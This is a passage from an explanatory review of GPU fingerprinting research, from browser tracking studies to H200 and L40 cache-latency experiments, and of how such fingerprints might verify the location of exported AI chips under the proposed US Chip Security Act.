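The method stopped working when the researchers updated the Nvidia driver, the software that runs the GPU, because the new version cleared much of the memory before they could read it. They also got no start-up values from a newer Nvidia card or from any ATI card. Clearing the memory protects users by stopping one program from reading data that another left behind, but it also removed the fingerprint, even though the chip had not changed.

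*A Hardware Fingerprint Using GPU Core Frequency Variations* (Li, Fu and Luo, 2015) proposed using clock speeds instead. In preliminary experiments, the fastest core in a GPU could run up to 2.2 times as fast as the slowest. The proposed design would measure 128 of a GPU's 2,880 cores and sort each speed into one of four ranges. If the speeds follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, boundaries at $\mu-0.674\sigma$, $\mu$ and $\mu+0.674\sigma$ make the four ranges equally likely. Each core then contributes two bits to a 256-bit fingerprint.

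This design needs extra measuring circuits, so it could not identify GPUs already in use. Li and colleagues also warned that cores slow down as they wear out, which could push a core's speed into a different range and change the fingerprint.

### Timing one unit at a time

DrawnApart, which Laor and colleagues first presented in 2022, measures speed without any extra circuits. A GPU contains many processing units that work in parallel; the one built into Intel's i5-8500 processor has 24. A web page using DrawnApart has the GPU draw several points at once, and the graphics software assigns the points to different units. One unit has to do a slow calculation for its point, while the others return a fixed value almost immediately. The whole drawing therefore takes about as long as that one unit's calculation.

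The page repeats this for other units, and in some versions for combinations of them. The resulting list of times, called a trace, is the fingerprint. The method works only because the graphics software assigns the points to units the same way every time.

The researchers tested 88 devices in nine groups. The desktop computers in each group came from a single order and had the same software. The phones were in Samsung's remote test laboratory, and some groups mixed versions such as the S10e and S10+, so the phones in those groups were not strictly identical. The table shows the best accuracy for each group, in percent.

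| Devices | GPU | Number | Random guess | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel i5-3470 | Intel HD 2500 | 10 | 10 | 93 |
| Intel i5-4590 | Intel HD 4600 | 23 | 4 | 64 |
| Intel i5-8500 | Intel UHD 630 | 15 | 7 | 56 |
| Intel i5-10500 | Nvidia GTX 1650 | 10 | 10 | 96 |
| Apple Mac mini | Apple M1 | 4 | 25 | 73 |
| Galaxy S8 | Mali-G71 | 6 | 17 | 37 |
| Galaxy S9 | Mali-G72 | 6 | 17 | 54 |
| Galaxy S10 | Mali-G76 | 8 | 13 | 54 |
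| Galaxy S20 | Mali-G77 | 6 | 17 | 93 |

Three existing browser fingerprinting programs mostly did no better than random guessing on the Intel machines, so DrawnApart was measuring something new. But DrawnApart's scores are the best from up to three ways of timing the drawing, and accuracy varied widely between them. On the ten i5-3470 computers, one method was 93% accurate and another 36%.

Restarting the computers also changed some of their fingerprints considerably, while others stayed the same. A classifier trained on the i5-3470 group was 50.3% accurate when tested after a reboot. Another classifier, trained on one version of the Chrome browser, was about 90% accurate on closely related versions but about 60% accurate after the next major update. Training it on both major versions brought accuracy back to about 90%. Temperatures between 26.4 and 37 °C made no difference.

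Laor and colleagues did not try to find the physical cause of the timing differences. A committee of WebGL experts suggested that the GPUs might differ in power consumption or response to heat. Testing either idea would require design and manufacturing information that only the chip makers have.

### Following volunteers' computers for months

In 2026 Laor and colleagues published an expanded journal version, which also reports results from volunteers who installed a browser extension. Between January and July 2021, the extension collected 370,392 fingerprints from 2,550 devices. It drew every combination of ten points, making $2^{10}=1{,}024$ measurements in about 1.6 seconds, and repeated this seven times.

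A neural network converted each trace into a shorter list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers trained it so that traces from the same device got similar embeddings and traces from different devices got different ones. They could then add a new device by storing a few of its embeddings, without retraining the network.

DrawnApart identified far fewer devices on its own than in the laboratory. When the researchers divided the data at random into known and new traces, it found the right device 23% to 29% of the time. A harder test treated only the first traces from each of about 2,000 devices as known and all later traces as new. Accuracy was 5.4% with one set of seven traces per device and 9.2% with ten sets. Random guessing would have scored 0.05%, so the traces carried information about the device, but much too little to identify it.

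DrawnApart's fingerprints were more useful in combination with other information. An existing program, FP-Stalker, follows a browser by linking successive records of its settings, and loses track when too many of those settings change. Adding DrawnApart helped it connect the records. The largest gain was for devices checked every six days, where the tracking time rose by 67%, from 18 to 30 days. At other intervals between two and seven days, it rose by 48% to 65%.

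The researchers compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The average similarity between different devices was 0.09. A device's similarity to its own first record stayed well above that for more than 130 days, although it slowly fell.

When DrawnApart was added to FP-Stalker, two records were accepted as the same device if their similarity exceeded 0.15. That threshold is close to the average similarity between different devices, so on its own it would probably let many of them through, but FP-Stalker had already ruled out most candidates by other means. Those other means would be of little help in a warehouse full of identical AI chips running identical software.

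### Checking a claimed GPU model

The journal version also tests whether DrawnApart can catch a thief who imitates someone else's browser. Some websites skip the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, if they recognise the browser. A thief who has stolen a password may also have copied the victim's browser settings, including the text that names the GPU and its software.

Laor and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the known devices with the same GPU name. At each login, they compared the new trace with the average for the name that the browser reported. Their strictest settings gave these results:

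| Similarity required | False claims detected | Honest logins that skip the second check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.752 | 99% | 19.4% |
| 0.857 | 99.9% | 9.0% |

At the 99% setting, 80.6% of legitimate logins had to pass the second check. That is acceptable for a website, because the user only has to type in a code. A verifier that used the same setting on AI chips, without a second check, would falsely flag about four in five legitimate chips.

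In this test, every false claim also gave a GPU name different from the device's real one. The check compares a trace with the average for all devices with the claimed GPU name and uses no record of the victim's own GPU. Laor and colleagues argue that their evaluation also covers an attacker with an identical GPU, because devices that share a name can still have distinguishable traces, but this test does not support that conclusion. The 99% is evidence that DrawnApart can detect a false model name, but not that it can tell one H200 from another.

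The researchers also gave every device the same challenge, based on a single mathematical function. They proposed varying it, so that a thief could not reuse a recorded answer. If a challenge consists of a sequence of up to $L$ commands chosen from $M$ possibilities, the number of challenges is

$$C=M+M^2+\dots+M^L.$$

Sequences of up to five commands, drawn from a set of ten, give 111,110 possible challenges. The DrawnApart paper leaves for later research how well the technique would work with each of them.

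### What browsers could do to prevent it

Laor and colleagues suggested several ways to protect people from DrawnApart, all of which change the browser or the graphics software. The table gives their assessment of each.

| Countermeasure | Cost to the user | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Block known tracking scripts | none stated | Block lists miss many trackers |
| Turn off WebGL | Google Maps, Microsoft Office Online and other major sites rely on it | none stated |
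| Let each page use only one unit, or draw without the GPU | Severe loss of speed | Current graphics interfaces cannot restrict a page to some of the units |
| Assign work to the units at random | The smallest of any option | The trace still contains information in a different order |
| Add more noise to the browser's clock | none stated | Identification stays well above chance |
| Detect scripts that behave like DrawnApart | none stated | The browser must then apply one of the other defences |
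| Remove access to clocks | none stated | Pages can find other ways to measure time |

The privacy-focused Tor Browser already compromises by leaving WebGL on but disabling a function that DrawnApart needs. Other existing defences do not stop DrawnApart. For example, some browser extensions add noise to the pictures that a page draws, but DrawnApart measures only how long the drawing takes.

DrawnApart measured the effect of only one countermeasure, adding noise to the clock. Chrome already changes its time readings by a random amount of up to 100 microseconds, and DrawnApart's normal results include this noise. On the 23 i5-4590 computers, simulating noise of up to 300 microseconds lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 37.6%. Increasing it to 1,100 microseconds lowered accuracy only to 31.3%, about seven times the rate for random guessing. Adding more noise also had a diminishing effect in the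 phone tests.

None of these figures comes from an AI chip. Browser clock noise affects a web page that has no other access to the computer, whereas the fingerprinting programs for data-centre GPUs run directly on the GPU.

### Racing to a shared counter

While working on DrawnApart, Laor and colleagues also built a prototype that fingerprints GPUs without a clock. The GPU's units all tried to acquire a lock that only one could hold at a time, and the prototype recorded the order in which they succeeded. On the group of ten i5-3470 computers, this order identified the right machine 98% of the time and took 150 milliseconds to collect. The DrawnApart version that had scored 93% on the same group took about eight seconds.

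The prototype used a browser interface that never came into general use. *LockedApart* (Laor and Oren, 2025) rebuilt it for WebGPU, which also lets web pages use the GPU for general computing. On six identical computers with Nvidia GTX 1650 GPUs, LockedApart was 16 times as fast as DrawnApart, and it was 1.5 times as accurate in Chrome and 1.2 times as accurate in Brave. On four Samsung Galaxy S23 phones, it was 310 times as fast and 1.8 times as accurate. The phone comparison is less even because DrawnApart was so slow that the researchers collected only 62 of its traces, compared with 750 for LockedApart.

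LockedApart was more accurate than DrawnApart but still not reliable. The accuracy scale on the researchers' chart ends at about 60%, which would put DrawnApart at around 40% or lower on the six GTX 1650 computers. In earlier laboratory tests on ten computers with the same processor and GPU, DrawnApart had scored 70% or 96%, depending on the timing method. Such different scores on similar hardware suggest that the browser version and test settings matter a lot. Laor and Oren planned to test larger groups of identical machines and to study what happens as a fingerprint ages.

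In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025) used a method called AtomicIncrement, in which many threads (separate strands of a program) try to read a shared counter and add one to it. The GPU lets only one thread do this at a time, so the number each thread reads shows its place in the queue.

Hohentanner and colleagues' classifier, which used AtomicIncrement, recognised devices from a pool of 500 with 70% accuracy, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. The pool was much larger than in the other race experiments. They also analysed more than two million fingerprints and reported that accuracy remained stable under various device conditions. However, the 70% alone does not show how well the method separates identical GPUs, because differences between models would also help the classifier.

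### Twenty-four H200s

Tee and Happel adapted AtomicIncrement for the kind of chip that a location test would have to identify. Their program runs simultaneously on all of a GPU's streaming multiprocessors, Nvidia's name for the processing units in its GPUs. In each round, one thread on every multiprocessor waits for a short random delay, then reads the shared counter and adds one. The seed in the verifier's challenge determines the delays and which threads take part, so a new seed produces a different race.

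The program warms up the GPU, then runs many rounds, resynchronising the multiprocessors at intervals, and joins all the counter values into one list. Tee and Happel arrived at this version by trial and error, because Nvidia does not publish enough about its chips for them to work out the best design in advance.

Suppose a GPU had only four multiprocessors, and in one round they read the values 2, 0, 3 and 1. On a second run, random variation swaps two of them, giving 2, 1, 3 and 0. The distance between the runs is the sum of the absolute differences, 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. If another GPU reads 0, 3, 1 and 2, its distance from the first run is 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 8. To identify GPUs reliably, distances between runs on the same GPU must be smaller than distances between different GPUs.

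Tee and Happel rented 24 H200 GPUs and ran the program on each one ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. Overall, the distances between runs on the same GPU were well separated from the distances between runs on different GPUs, but occasionally two runs on the same GPU differed a lot.

The identification test used eight of the ten runs for enrolment and treated the other two as new measurements. It assigned each new fingerprint to the GPU with the closest enrolled fingerprint and averaged the results over the possible ways of dividing the runs. A second version of the test ran the program twice and used whichever fingerprint matched more closely. The comparison needed no machine learning.

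| Measurement | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
| Better of two runs | 100% | 98.5–100% |

Pairing helps because large errors are rare. If 1.2% of runs fail and the failures are independent, both runs will fail in only about one pair in 7,000. But if a chip has changed since enrolment, perhaps because it is hotter, both runs may be wrong in the same way. A second run also gives a wrong GPU another chance to resemble the record, so a verifier might need a stricter threshold.

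The confidence intervals match those for 480 independent runs and 240 independent pairs. However, all the runs came from 24 GPUs, so the intervals describe further runs on those GPUs better than they describe other H200s. At the same confidence level, 24 successes out of 24 are compatible with up to about 14% of all H200s failing the paired test.

The experiment also sets no distance threshold, which verification requires. If a run is unusually far from its own GPU's record but even further from every other GPU's, closest-match identification counts it as a success, though a verifier might reject it. Tee and Happel published no false alarm rate for any threshold, so the occasional large distances on a single GPU could cause more false alarms than the 98.8% suggests.

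The experiment tested 16 seeds separately on eight GPUs. Fingerprints from different seeds were clearly further apart than those from the same seed. It did not establish whether someone could predict the answer to one seed from the answers to others.

### Measuring delays across the chip

The time that data takes to cross a GPU may help explain the outcomes of these races. The streaming multiprocessors in an Nvidia GPU share a large cache of recently used data, divided into many sections called slices. Each multiprocessor waits longer for data from some slices than from others, and which slices are slower depends on the multiprocessor's position.

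Alpay and Alpay used these delays as a fingerprint. In their program, one multiprocessor at a time repeatedly reads the same memory address and counts the clock cycles until the data arrives. The program does this for every multiprocessor and a set of addresses, which produces a map of the chip's delays.

In one test, an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer GPU, ran at full load for six hours at a median temperature of 62 °C, and a map was recorded about once a minute. The delay for a typical multiprocessor varied by only 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average. Every later map had a correlation of at least 0.9997 with the first, where 1 would mean an identical pattern.

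Alpay and Alpay then compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000. They removed differences in average delay and in the size of the variations, leaving only the shape of each multiprocessor's pattern. A classifier assigned all 358 patterns to the right GPU.

This 100% result does not show that identical chips can be told apart, because the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 are different products. A verifier could distinguish them just by counting their multiprocessors (170 and 188), and they also have different amounts of cache. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier research for the claim that chips of the same model can be told apart.

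They also showed that the delays reveal a GPU's design. The multiprocessors in an H200 form two groups of 66, and reading memory that belongs to the other group takes 31 cycles longer. A B200, which contains two pieces of silicon, has two groups of 74 and an extra delay of 30 cycles. An older V100 has no such division. These patterns could reveal that a provider is renting out a V100 as a B200, but they probably can't distinguish one B200 from another, because every properly working B200 should have the same division.

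They had used network timing to place this B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre. They did not test whether they could tell it apart from another B200, so they did not demonstrate both identification and close location on a single AI chip.

### Two identical L40s

*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) provides the missing comparison, though with only two chips. They measured the delay from each of the 142 active multiprocessors in the L40, a data-centre GPU, to 256 memory addresses. The delays ranged from 222 to 339 cycles, and repeated measurements typically varied by less than 0.01 cycles.

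A simple formula describes most of the pattern:

$$L=\mu+a+b,$$

where $L$ is the delay, $\mu$ the average over the whole chip, $a$ the adjustment for the multiprocessor and $b$ the adjustment for the slice of cache. With an average of 277.5 cycles, a multiprocessor that is 20 cycles slower than average reading from a slice that is 10 cycles faster should take 287.5 cycles. This formula explains 87% of the variation. The rest depends on particular combinations of multiprocessor and slice.

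The second L40 had almost the same average delay, 277.8 cycles, but a different pattern. The correlation between the two maps was only 0.63, and the delays of corresponding multiprocessors differed by up to 37.7 cycles. A classifier distinguished the two chips every time, even after the researchers removed the difference in averages.

Alpay and Başaran think the patterns differ partly because of manufacturing variation and partly because different multiprocessors are switched off. The full design has 144 multiprocessors and each L40 uses 142, so there are 10,296 possible pairs of inactive ones. If this were the only difference between chips, many chips in a fleet of 100,000 would have to share a fingerprint. Manufacturing variation could make the chips more distinctive, but two L40s are too few to show by how much. The two cards also had different drivers, so software may account for some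 of the difference between their patterns.

The same pattern may not exist on other AI chips. According to Alpay and Başaran, earlier measurements of the V100, A100 and H100 found that all the multiprocessors had roughly equal average delays. On those chips, delays differed only when measured between particular multiprocessors and sections of memory, so a fingerprint would need those finer measurements.

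Finer timing details are also more sensitive to the chip's workload. After an hour at full load, the average delays of the L40's multiprocessors had drifted by at most 0.08 cycles. But a program trained on an idle chip to recognise individual multiprocessors from their delays to 32 addresses got only 8.5% right under load. Training it under load raised this to 91.4%. This suggests that a verifier should enrol a chip under the same load it will use for later checks, although the percentages are for recognising parts of one chip and don't measure how well a verifier could recognise the whole chip.

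When a GPU is busy with other work, it takes longer to answer timed tasks. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) uses these delays to infer how busy a GPU is. A verifier measuring a fingerprint would instead have to prevent the delays or correct for them.

### Conditions still to test

No published experiment has tried to identify individual AI chips at anything close to the scale of a national export programme. Tee and Happel tested 24 H200s, the largest set of identical data-centre GPUs in these studies, and expect that a larger set would require more fingerprints per chip, both at enrolment and at each check. Laor and colleagues expect DrawnApart to work for hundreds of thousands of devices, but only if other information about the browser narrows the search first. A verifier that already knows which chip it should be checking doesn't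 need to search, but it still needs to know how often another chip of the same model would pass.

Another gap in the evidence is the effect of temperature. DrawnApart's laboratory tests covered a range of about ten degrees, and the long runs on the RTX 5090 and L40 took place at fairly steady temperatures of just over 60 °C, but GPUs in the Longhorn cluster differed by more than 30 °C while doing the same kind of work. Heat changed the fingerprints of phone sensors, but nobody has measured how much it changes those of H200s. Tee and Happel suggest either recording each chip's fingerprint over a range of conditions or modelling the changes and correcting for them.

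The evidence on ageing is equally thin. DrawnApart recorded GPU fingerprints drifting slowly over 130 days, the longest such record in this literature, but on ordinary computers whose software also changed during that time. The longest continuous test of a delay map lasted six hours, but an exported AI chip may work at high load for years. Li and colleagues warned about wear as a prediction, and no study has since enrolled new AI chips and measured them again after long use.

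A chip enrolled before sale would also have to be switched off, shipped and installed in another machine before its first check. Tee and Happel list transport and power cycles among the conditions that still need testing. The drop to 50.3% after a restart in DrawnApart's laboratory tests is a reason to test them early, although it may reflect the browser and graphics software as much as the hardware.

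No one has published a test of deliberate masking on an AI chip. Some fingerprints survived heavy use in the full-load experiments, but the researchers were not trying to disguise the chips. The nearest result is from simulated clock noise on 23 desktop computers, which was intended to protect people browsing the web. Tee and Happel say that establishing their method's security would probably take several rounds of testers trying to defeat it and developers improving it.

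## What changes when the operator controls the machine

In their phone experiments, Das and colleagues considered a website or advertiser that measures a phone without its owner noticing. An operator notices every check on an AI chip, because the verifier has to request it and the program runs on the operator's own machine. The operator therefore has more chances to interfere than a phone's owner, but also has to give the verifier an answer.

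### Who controls which part of the test

The table compares four published settings. The login column describes Laor and colleagues' test for thieves imitating a customer's browser. In the rented GPU case, which Alpay and Alpay studied, a customer doubts what the provider says about a machine.

| | Phone tracking | Website login | Rented GPU | Exported AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the measuring program | Website | Website | Customer | Operator, when the verifier asks |
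| Whose machine runs it | Phone owner's | Visitor's | Provider's | Operator's |
| Who controls heat, power and other software | Phone owner | Visitor | Provider | Operator |
| Who chooses the challenge | Website | Website | Customer | Verifier |
| Who holds the enrolment record | Website | Website | Customer | Verifier |
| Who gains from a match | Website | Website and honest visitor | Customer and honest provider | Verifier and honest operator |

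In every column, the party checking the device does not control it. The columns differ in how hard the party in control is likely to try to cheat. In their tracking scenario, Laor and colleagues assume that users do nothing to disguise their hardware. IAPS considers operators ranging from companies that badly want to avoid being caught to states that don't mind discovery. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* plans for states that physically possess the chips and might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

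Monfared and colleagues distinguish cases by what the verifier can trust. The verifier might trust the computer that contains the GPU but not the GPU itself, or might trust only a protected area of that computer. The manufacturer's confidential-computing mode might also protect both the computer and the GPU. They concentrate on the hardest case, in which the operator may have modified the software on both. They write that even on an H100, someone with full control of the computer can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters. They present their own timing tests as indications, not proof, that a GPU is busy.

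A fingerprint doesn't rely on those counters, but its result still reaches the verifier through software that the operator controls. Alpay and Alpay protect their measurements with hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the underlying file. This reveals tampering with a saved measurement, but it can't show that the measurement was genuine when it was saved. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their method does not prove the machine's firmware is intact.

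Enrolment also differs between the rented GPU and the exported chip. The provider already controls a rented GPU when the customer first measures it, so later matches can show that it is still the same machine but not that it was the right one at the start. Tee and Happel would enrol each chip before its sale, which is safer, although somebody must still link each fingerprint to the right chip's identity. *Biometric Recognition* (2010), a National Research Council report, likewise points out that a person's stored face or fingerprint does not guarantee that the details filed with it are correct.

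### Why an operator needs a match

A phone's owner gains privacy when a website fails to recognise the phone, but an operator who has to prove that a particular chip is in a declared data centre gains nothing from masking its fingerprint, because a masked chip looks like a missing one. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, verification should make it difficult to lie without getting caught, and by that standard a mask fails if the verifier notices it.

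The argument depends on what the verifier uses the fingerprint for. The National Research Council contrasts systems that let people in with watch lists that keep them out. People seeking entry want to be recognised, but people on a watch list have little or no reason to cooperate.

A declared chip has to match its enrolment record to pass a routine check, so an operator who masked its fingerprint would make it fail. But if investigators found AI chips in a country barred from importing them and searched the enrolment records to learn who bought them, a match would incriminate the buyer. The buyer would then gain from masking, just as a phone's owner does. IAPS lists tracking down missing chips and identifying bad actors in the supply chain among the possible uses of location verification.

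A failed check must also have consequences for the operator. IAPS suggests that regulators could investigate, slow the chip's connections to other chips until the owner explains the failure, or disable a chip whose location they cannot verify. The prospect of an investigation may be enough to deter a company that fears exposure. A state that doesn't mind exposure would care mainly about losing the chips or the smuggling network that supplies them, though IAPS expects evading the checks would also raise its costs.

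### When mismatches are common

If a verifier checked 100,000 honest chips and 1.2% failed, each round would produce 1,200 false alarms. The 1.2% is used here for illustration and comes from Tee and Happel's experiment on 24 H200s, where it was the share of single runs whose closest record belonged to the wrong GPU. The experiment did not measure a false-alarm rate, which would require a threshold and could be higher or lower.

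If an operator had moved 100 chips and their replacements all failed the check, the verifier would see about 1,300 failures, 1,200 of them from genuine chips. Disabling every chip that failed would shut those down too, so the verifier would be tempted to excuse single failures. An operator could then pass off a masked or missing chip as an ordinary error. Loosening the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but more wrong chips would pass.

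Repeating the check helps if honest chips fail at random. A second check of the 1,300 chips would leave about 14 honest chips along with the 100 suspicious ones, and the verifier could reasonably investigate them all.

Honest failures may not be random, though. When Alpay and Başaran trained a program on an idle L40, it was bad at recognising the chip's individual multiprocessors once the chip was busy. If a data centre's chips ran hotter or busier than they did at enrolment, many might fail together and keep failing, so a second check would clear hardly any of them. The verifier could enrol those chips again, but it would be doing so on machines that the operator controls.

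The false-alarm rate therefore limits how severe the consequences of an alarm can be. Laor and colleagues could send four in five honest visitors to a second login check because that check takes only a few seconds, but the second check for an AI chip might be an inspector's visit. The National Research Council adds that the rules for appeals and exceptions can strengthen or undermine any recognition system, however accurate its measurements.

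### The conditions for a secure fingerprint

Tee and Happel set several conditions for a fingerprint that could replace a chip's secret key. The chip's responses must be consistent and differ enough from those of other chips. The remaining conditions concern an operator who is trying to cheat.

The operator must not be able to predict the challenges. Before the sale, the verifier would run the program on each chip with a set of random seeds and store the results. Each later check would use a fresh seed from that set. The number of possible seeds must be too large for the operator to record every answer in advance. In Laor and colleagues' small example for DrawnApart, recording the answers to all 111,110 challenges at one a second would take just over 30 hours. Tee and Happel's program takes 2.9 seconds to run, so if its seed were a 32-bit number, with about 4.3 billion possible values, recording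 every answer on one chip would take nearly 400 years.

The verifier can use only the seeds it enrolled, because only the chip should be able to produce the right fingerprint. By contrast, Monfared and colleagues send GPUs puzzles whose answers the verifier can check by calculation. One fingerprint check a week for five years would use 260 seeds. With eight enrolment runs per seed, as in Tee and Happel's experiment, enrolling one chip would take about 1.7 hours. That seems acceptable for an expensive chip, but daily checks would raise it to nearly 12 hours.

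The running time must also be stable. If it varies, an operator can move the chip and hide the signal's extra travel time within that variation. An operator who found a way to finish the program early could also use the time saved to hide this delay.

Finally, nobody without the chip should be able to simulate it fast enough to answer in time. Tee and Happel want this to hold even if the operator has the fingerprinting program and has seen how other GPUs answer the same seed. This is hard to achieve because an operator with thousands of chips could collect many such answers.

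The conditions on seeds, running time and simulation prevent an operator from passing a check dishonestly. The operator can still make a chip fail the check, so the verifier has to rely on the consequences of failure to guard against masking.

Tee and Happel accept that someone might defeat any one fingerprinting function and propose developing many different ones. An operator would be unlikely to defeat them all and could never be sure which would come next. The phone results give this idea some support, since calibrating the accelerometer did little to hide a phone while its gyroscope still identified it.

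The protection is weaker if several functions measure the same physical trait, because one mask might then affect them all. The verifier would also have to run its reserve functions on every chip at enrolment and keep them secret for years, because a function invented after a chip is sold has no trustworthy earlier record for comparison.

Using several functions at once could also increase false alarms. If each of five functions wrongly failed 1.2% of honest chips, independently of the others, and the verifier required all five to match, 5.9% of honest chips would fail.

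### Refusing to answer, or answering late

Alpay and Alpay concede that whoever controls a machine can refuse to run their program, cut the power or avoid the network services that the test needs. They recommend the method for providers who cooperate.

That party can also delay the reply, which can only make the chip look farther away. The distance limits can be loose even when nobody interferes. Measurements from the nearest station put a rented V100 within 298 km of it, compared with 79 km for the B200, because the V100 had no station close by.

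IAPS proposes a time limit for replies. If a chip takes longer than a set number of milliseconds to reply, the verifier cannot rule out that it is in a restricted country. An operator who has to show that a chip is not in a restricted country therefore gains nothing by delaying its reply, just as an operator who has to prove a chip's identity gains nothing by masking its fingerprint.

A chip can miss the time limit even when its operator is honest. In the network data that IAPS used, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, about nine times the distance. IAPS thinks it would be very difficult to tell whether a poor location estimate is deliberate. The verifier faces the same difficulty when a fingerprint does not match.

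### Silence, unmatched answers and wrong matches

A chip may not answer a check because its operator has refused, because the network is down, or because the chip is still in a warehouse. IAPS would treat a chip that stops reporting as suspicious. The phone masking tests do not cover this case, since they analysed only phones that supplied readings. The login test is a closer parallel, because Laor and colleagues would send every visitor whose browser does not name its GPU to the second check. Such visits made up just under 1% of their data, so the policy would inconvenience few people. A verifier could be equally strict about chips that stop reporting if this happened as rarely among operators who follow the rules.

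An answer may also match no record closely enough. It could come from a masked chip, a chip that nobody enrolled, or the right chip after heat or wear has changed its fingerprint. The measurement could also have failed. Alpay and Alpay look for signs of that, such as missing multiprocessors or a steady drift in the delays, but a clean measurement that matches nothing could still have any of the other three causes.

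The phone results are most relevant to these unmatched answers. They show that noise can greatly weaken the link between a device and its fingerprint, and that some traits survive when a mask hides others. But the classifiers in the masking tests had to pick an enrolled phone, so their scores don't show whether a masked phone resembled a different enrolled phone or none at all.

The remaining possibility is that an answer matches a chip that did not produce it. In the phone tests this happened by accident, which is enough for an owner who doesn't care which phone the website sees. But an operator who has moved a chip needs the replacement's answer to match the moved chip's record. If the replacement's masked answer were equally likely to resemble any of 100,000 records, it would resemble the right one on average once in 100,000 attempts. To do better than chance, the operator would have to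 impersonate the moved chip deliberately, and none of the phone masking studies attempted impersonation.

After a failed check, the verifier could search the other enrolment records. A close match with another enrolled chip would suggest that the operator had installed that chip in place of the declared one. Such a match is much more specific evidence than an answer that matches nothing.

### Testing a chip whose operator is masking it

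None of the GPU studies reports a test against an operator who deliberately masks a chip. Laor and colleagues say their scenario for catching thieves covers impersonation, not users who want to hide.

Alpay and Alpay describe one of their tests as using "adversarial load". They kept an RTX PRO 6000 fully busy while filling 60 to 90 GiB of its memory, and its map of delays still had a correlation of more than 0.999 with the first map. This is good evidence that heavy use alone doesn't disguise a chip, but they didn't design the load to disguise it.

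Alpay and Başaran say that hiding which multiprocessor a program runs on would require overcoming differences of up to 57 cycles, far larger than the measurement noise. They did not test whether anyone could do it, and hiding a multiprocessor is a different task from hiding a whole chip.

A verifier could run a proper trial by enrolling several hundred chips of one model and fixing the thresholds in advance. One team would play the operator and try to mask some of the chips. The remaining chips would do ordinary work for months, through restarts, moves and temperature changes. The people judging the answers would not know which chips the team had altered.

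The most important results would be how often unaltered chips fail the fingerprint check, how often masked chips fail it, and whether the judges can tell a masked chip from a hot or faulty one. The trial should also measure how often an unaltered chip passes as another of the same model, and how often the team can make a chip do so deliberately. It should also measure how much a mask slows the chip, since an operator may not accept a large slowdown.

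Showing that the false-alarm rate is low enough to be useful takes a lot of data. If $n$ independent checks on honest chips produce no failures, the verifier can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks without a failure, and repeated checks on the same few chips would not count as independent. Even at a rate of 0.1%, checking 100,000 chips would produce about 100 false alarms each round.

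The organisers should also let the team playing the operator explain its failures, because masking protects the operator only if the verifier accepts the excuses. The organisers could publish how often each outcome occurred without revealing how the team altered the chips.

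## Tracking rules and a case of faked chips

Masking a chip's fingerprint would do the most damage to a tracking system that had no other way to identify or find the chip. The rules before the US Congress in December 2026 would let regulators choose among physical inspections, signed statements from companies and timing checks over the internet, so they would not create such a system. The most detailed public version of the rules does not mention physical fingerprints.

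### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would make the Commerce Department require safeguards against smuggling for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* lists the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. Chairman Brian Mast said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the country needed confidence that exported chips would not end up with the Chinese military.

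Supporters then tried to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-July the Senate's version was due to include it, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). A senior House Republican released a text of the bill on 8 December. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Reuters), Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) wrote that the text contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote that week. In *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the Swedish site Techkoll lists the Chip Security Act as one of three chip measures in the text. Both chambers still had to hold their final votes.

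The fullest public version of the terms is an amendment that Huizenga offered to the House defence bill in June, though negotiators may have changed the terms since. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the text softened one of the other two measures, the one on chipmaking equipment.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would let Commerce accept several kinds of safeguard. Inspectors could periodically audit the chips at their approved destination. A company headquartered in the United States, or another that Commerce considers reliable, could periodically confirm that all its chips are accounted for. The US company would have to certify that it keeps continuous control of them, including their repair and disposal. This confirmation, which the bill calls an attestation, is a statement by the company and does not involve the attestation key inside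 a chip. Alternatively, the chip could respond to timing checks from a trusted landmark server. Commerce could also accept any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

A fingerprint could qualify under that last category, or it could identify the chip during a timing check. The amendment does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. That would be an obstacle for Li and colleagues' design, which adds measuring circuits, but not for Tee and Happel's fingerprint, which is a program that runs on existing chips.

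The timetable makes an early role for fingerprints unlikely. Commerce would have to meet these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days after enactment |
| Propose regulations | 270 days after enactment |
| Issue the final rule and require a mechanism for exported chips | 1 year after enactment |
| Assess possible improvements for the first time | 2 years after enactment |
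| Require improved mechanisms, if it chooses to | 2 years after the assessment |

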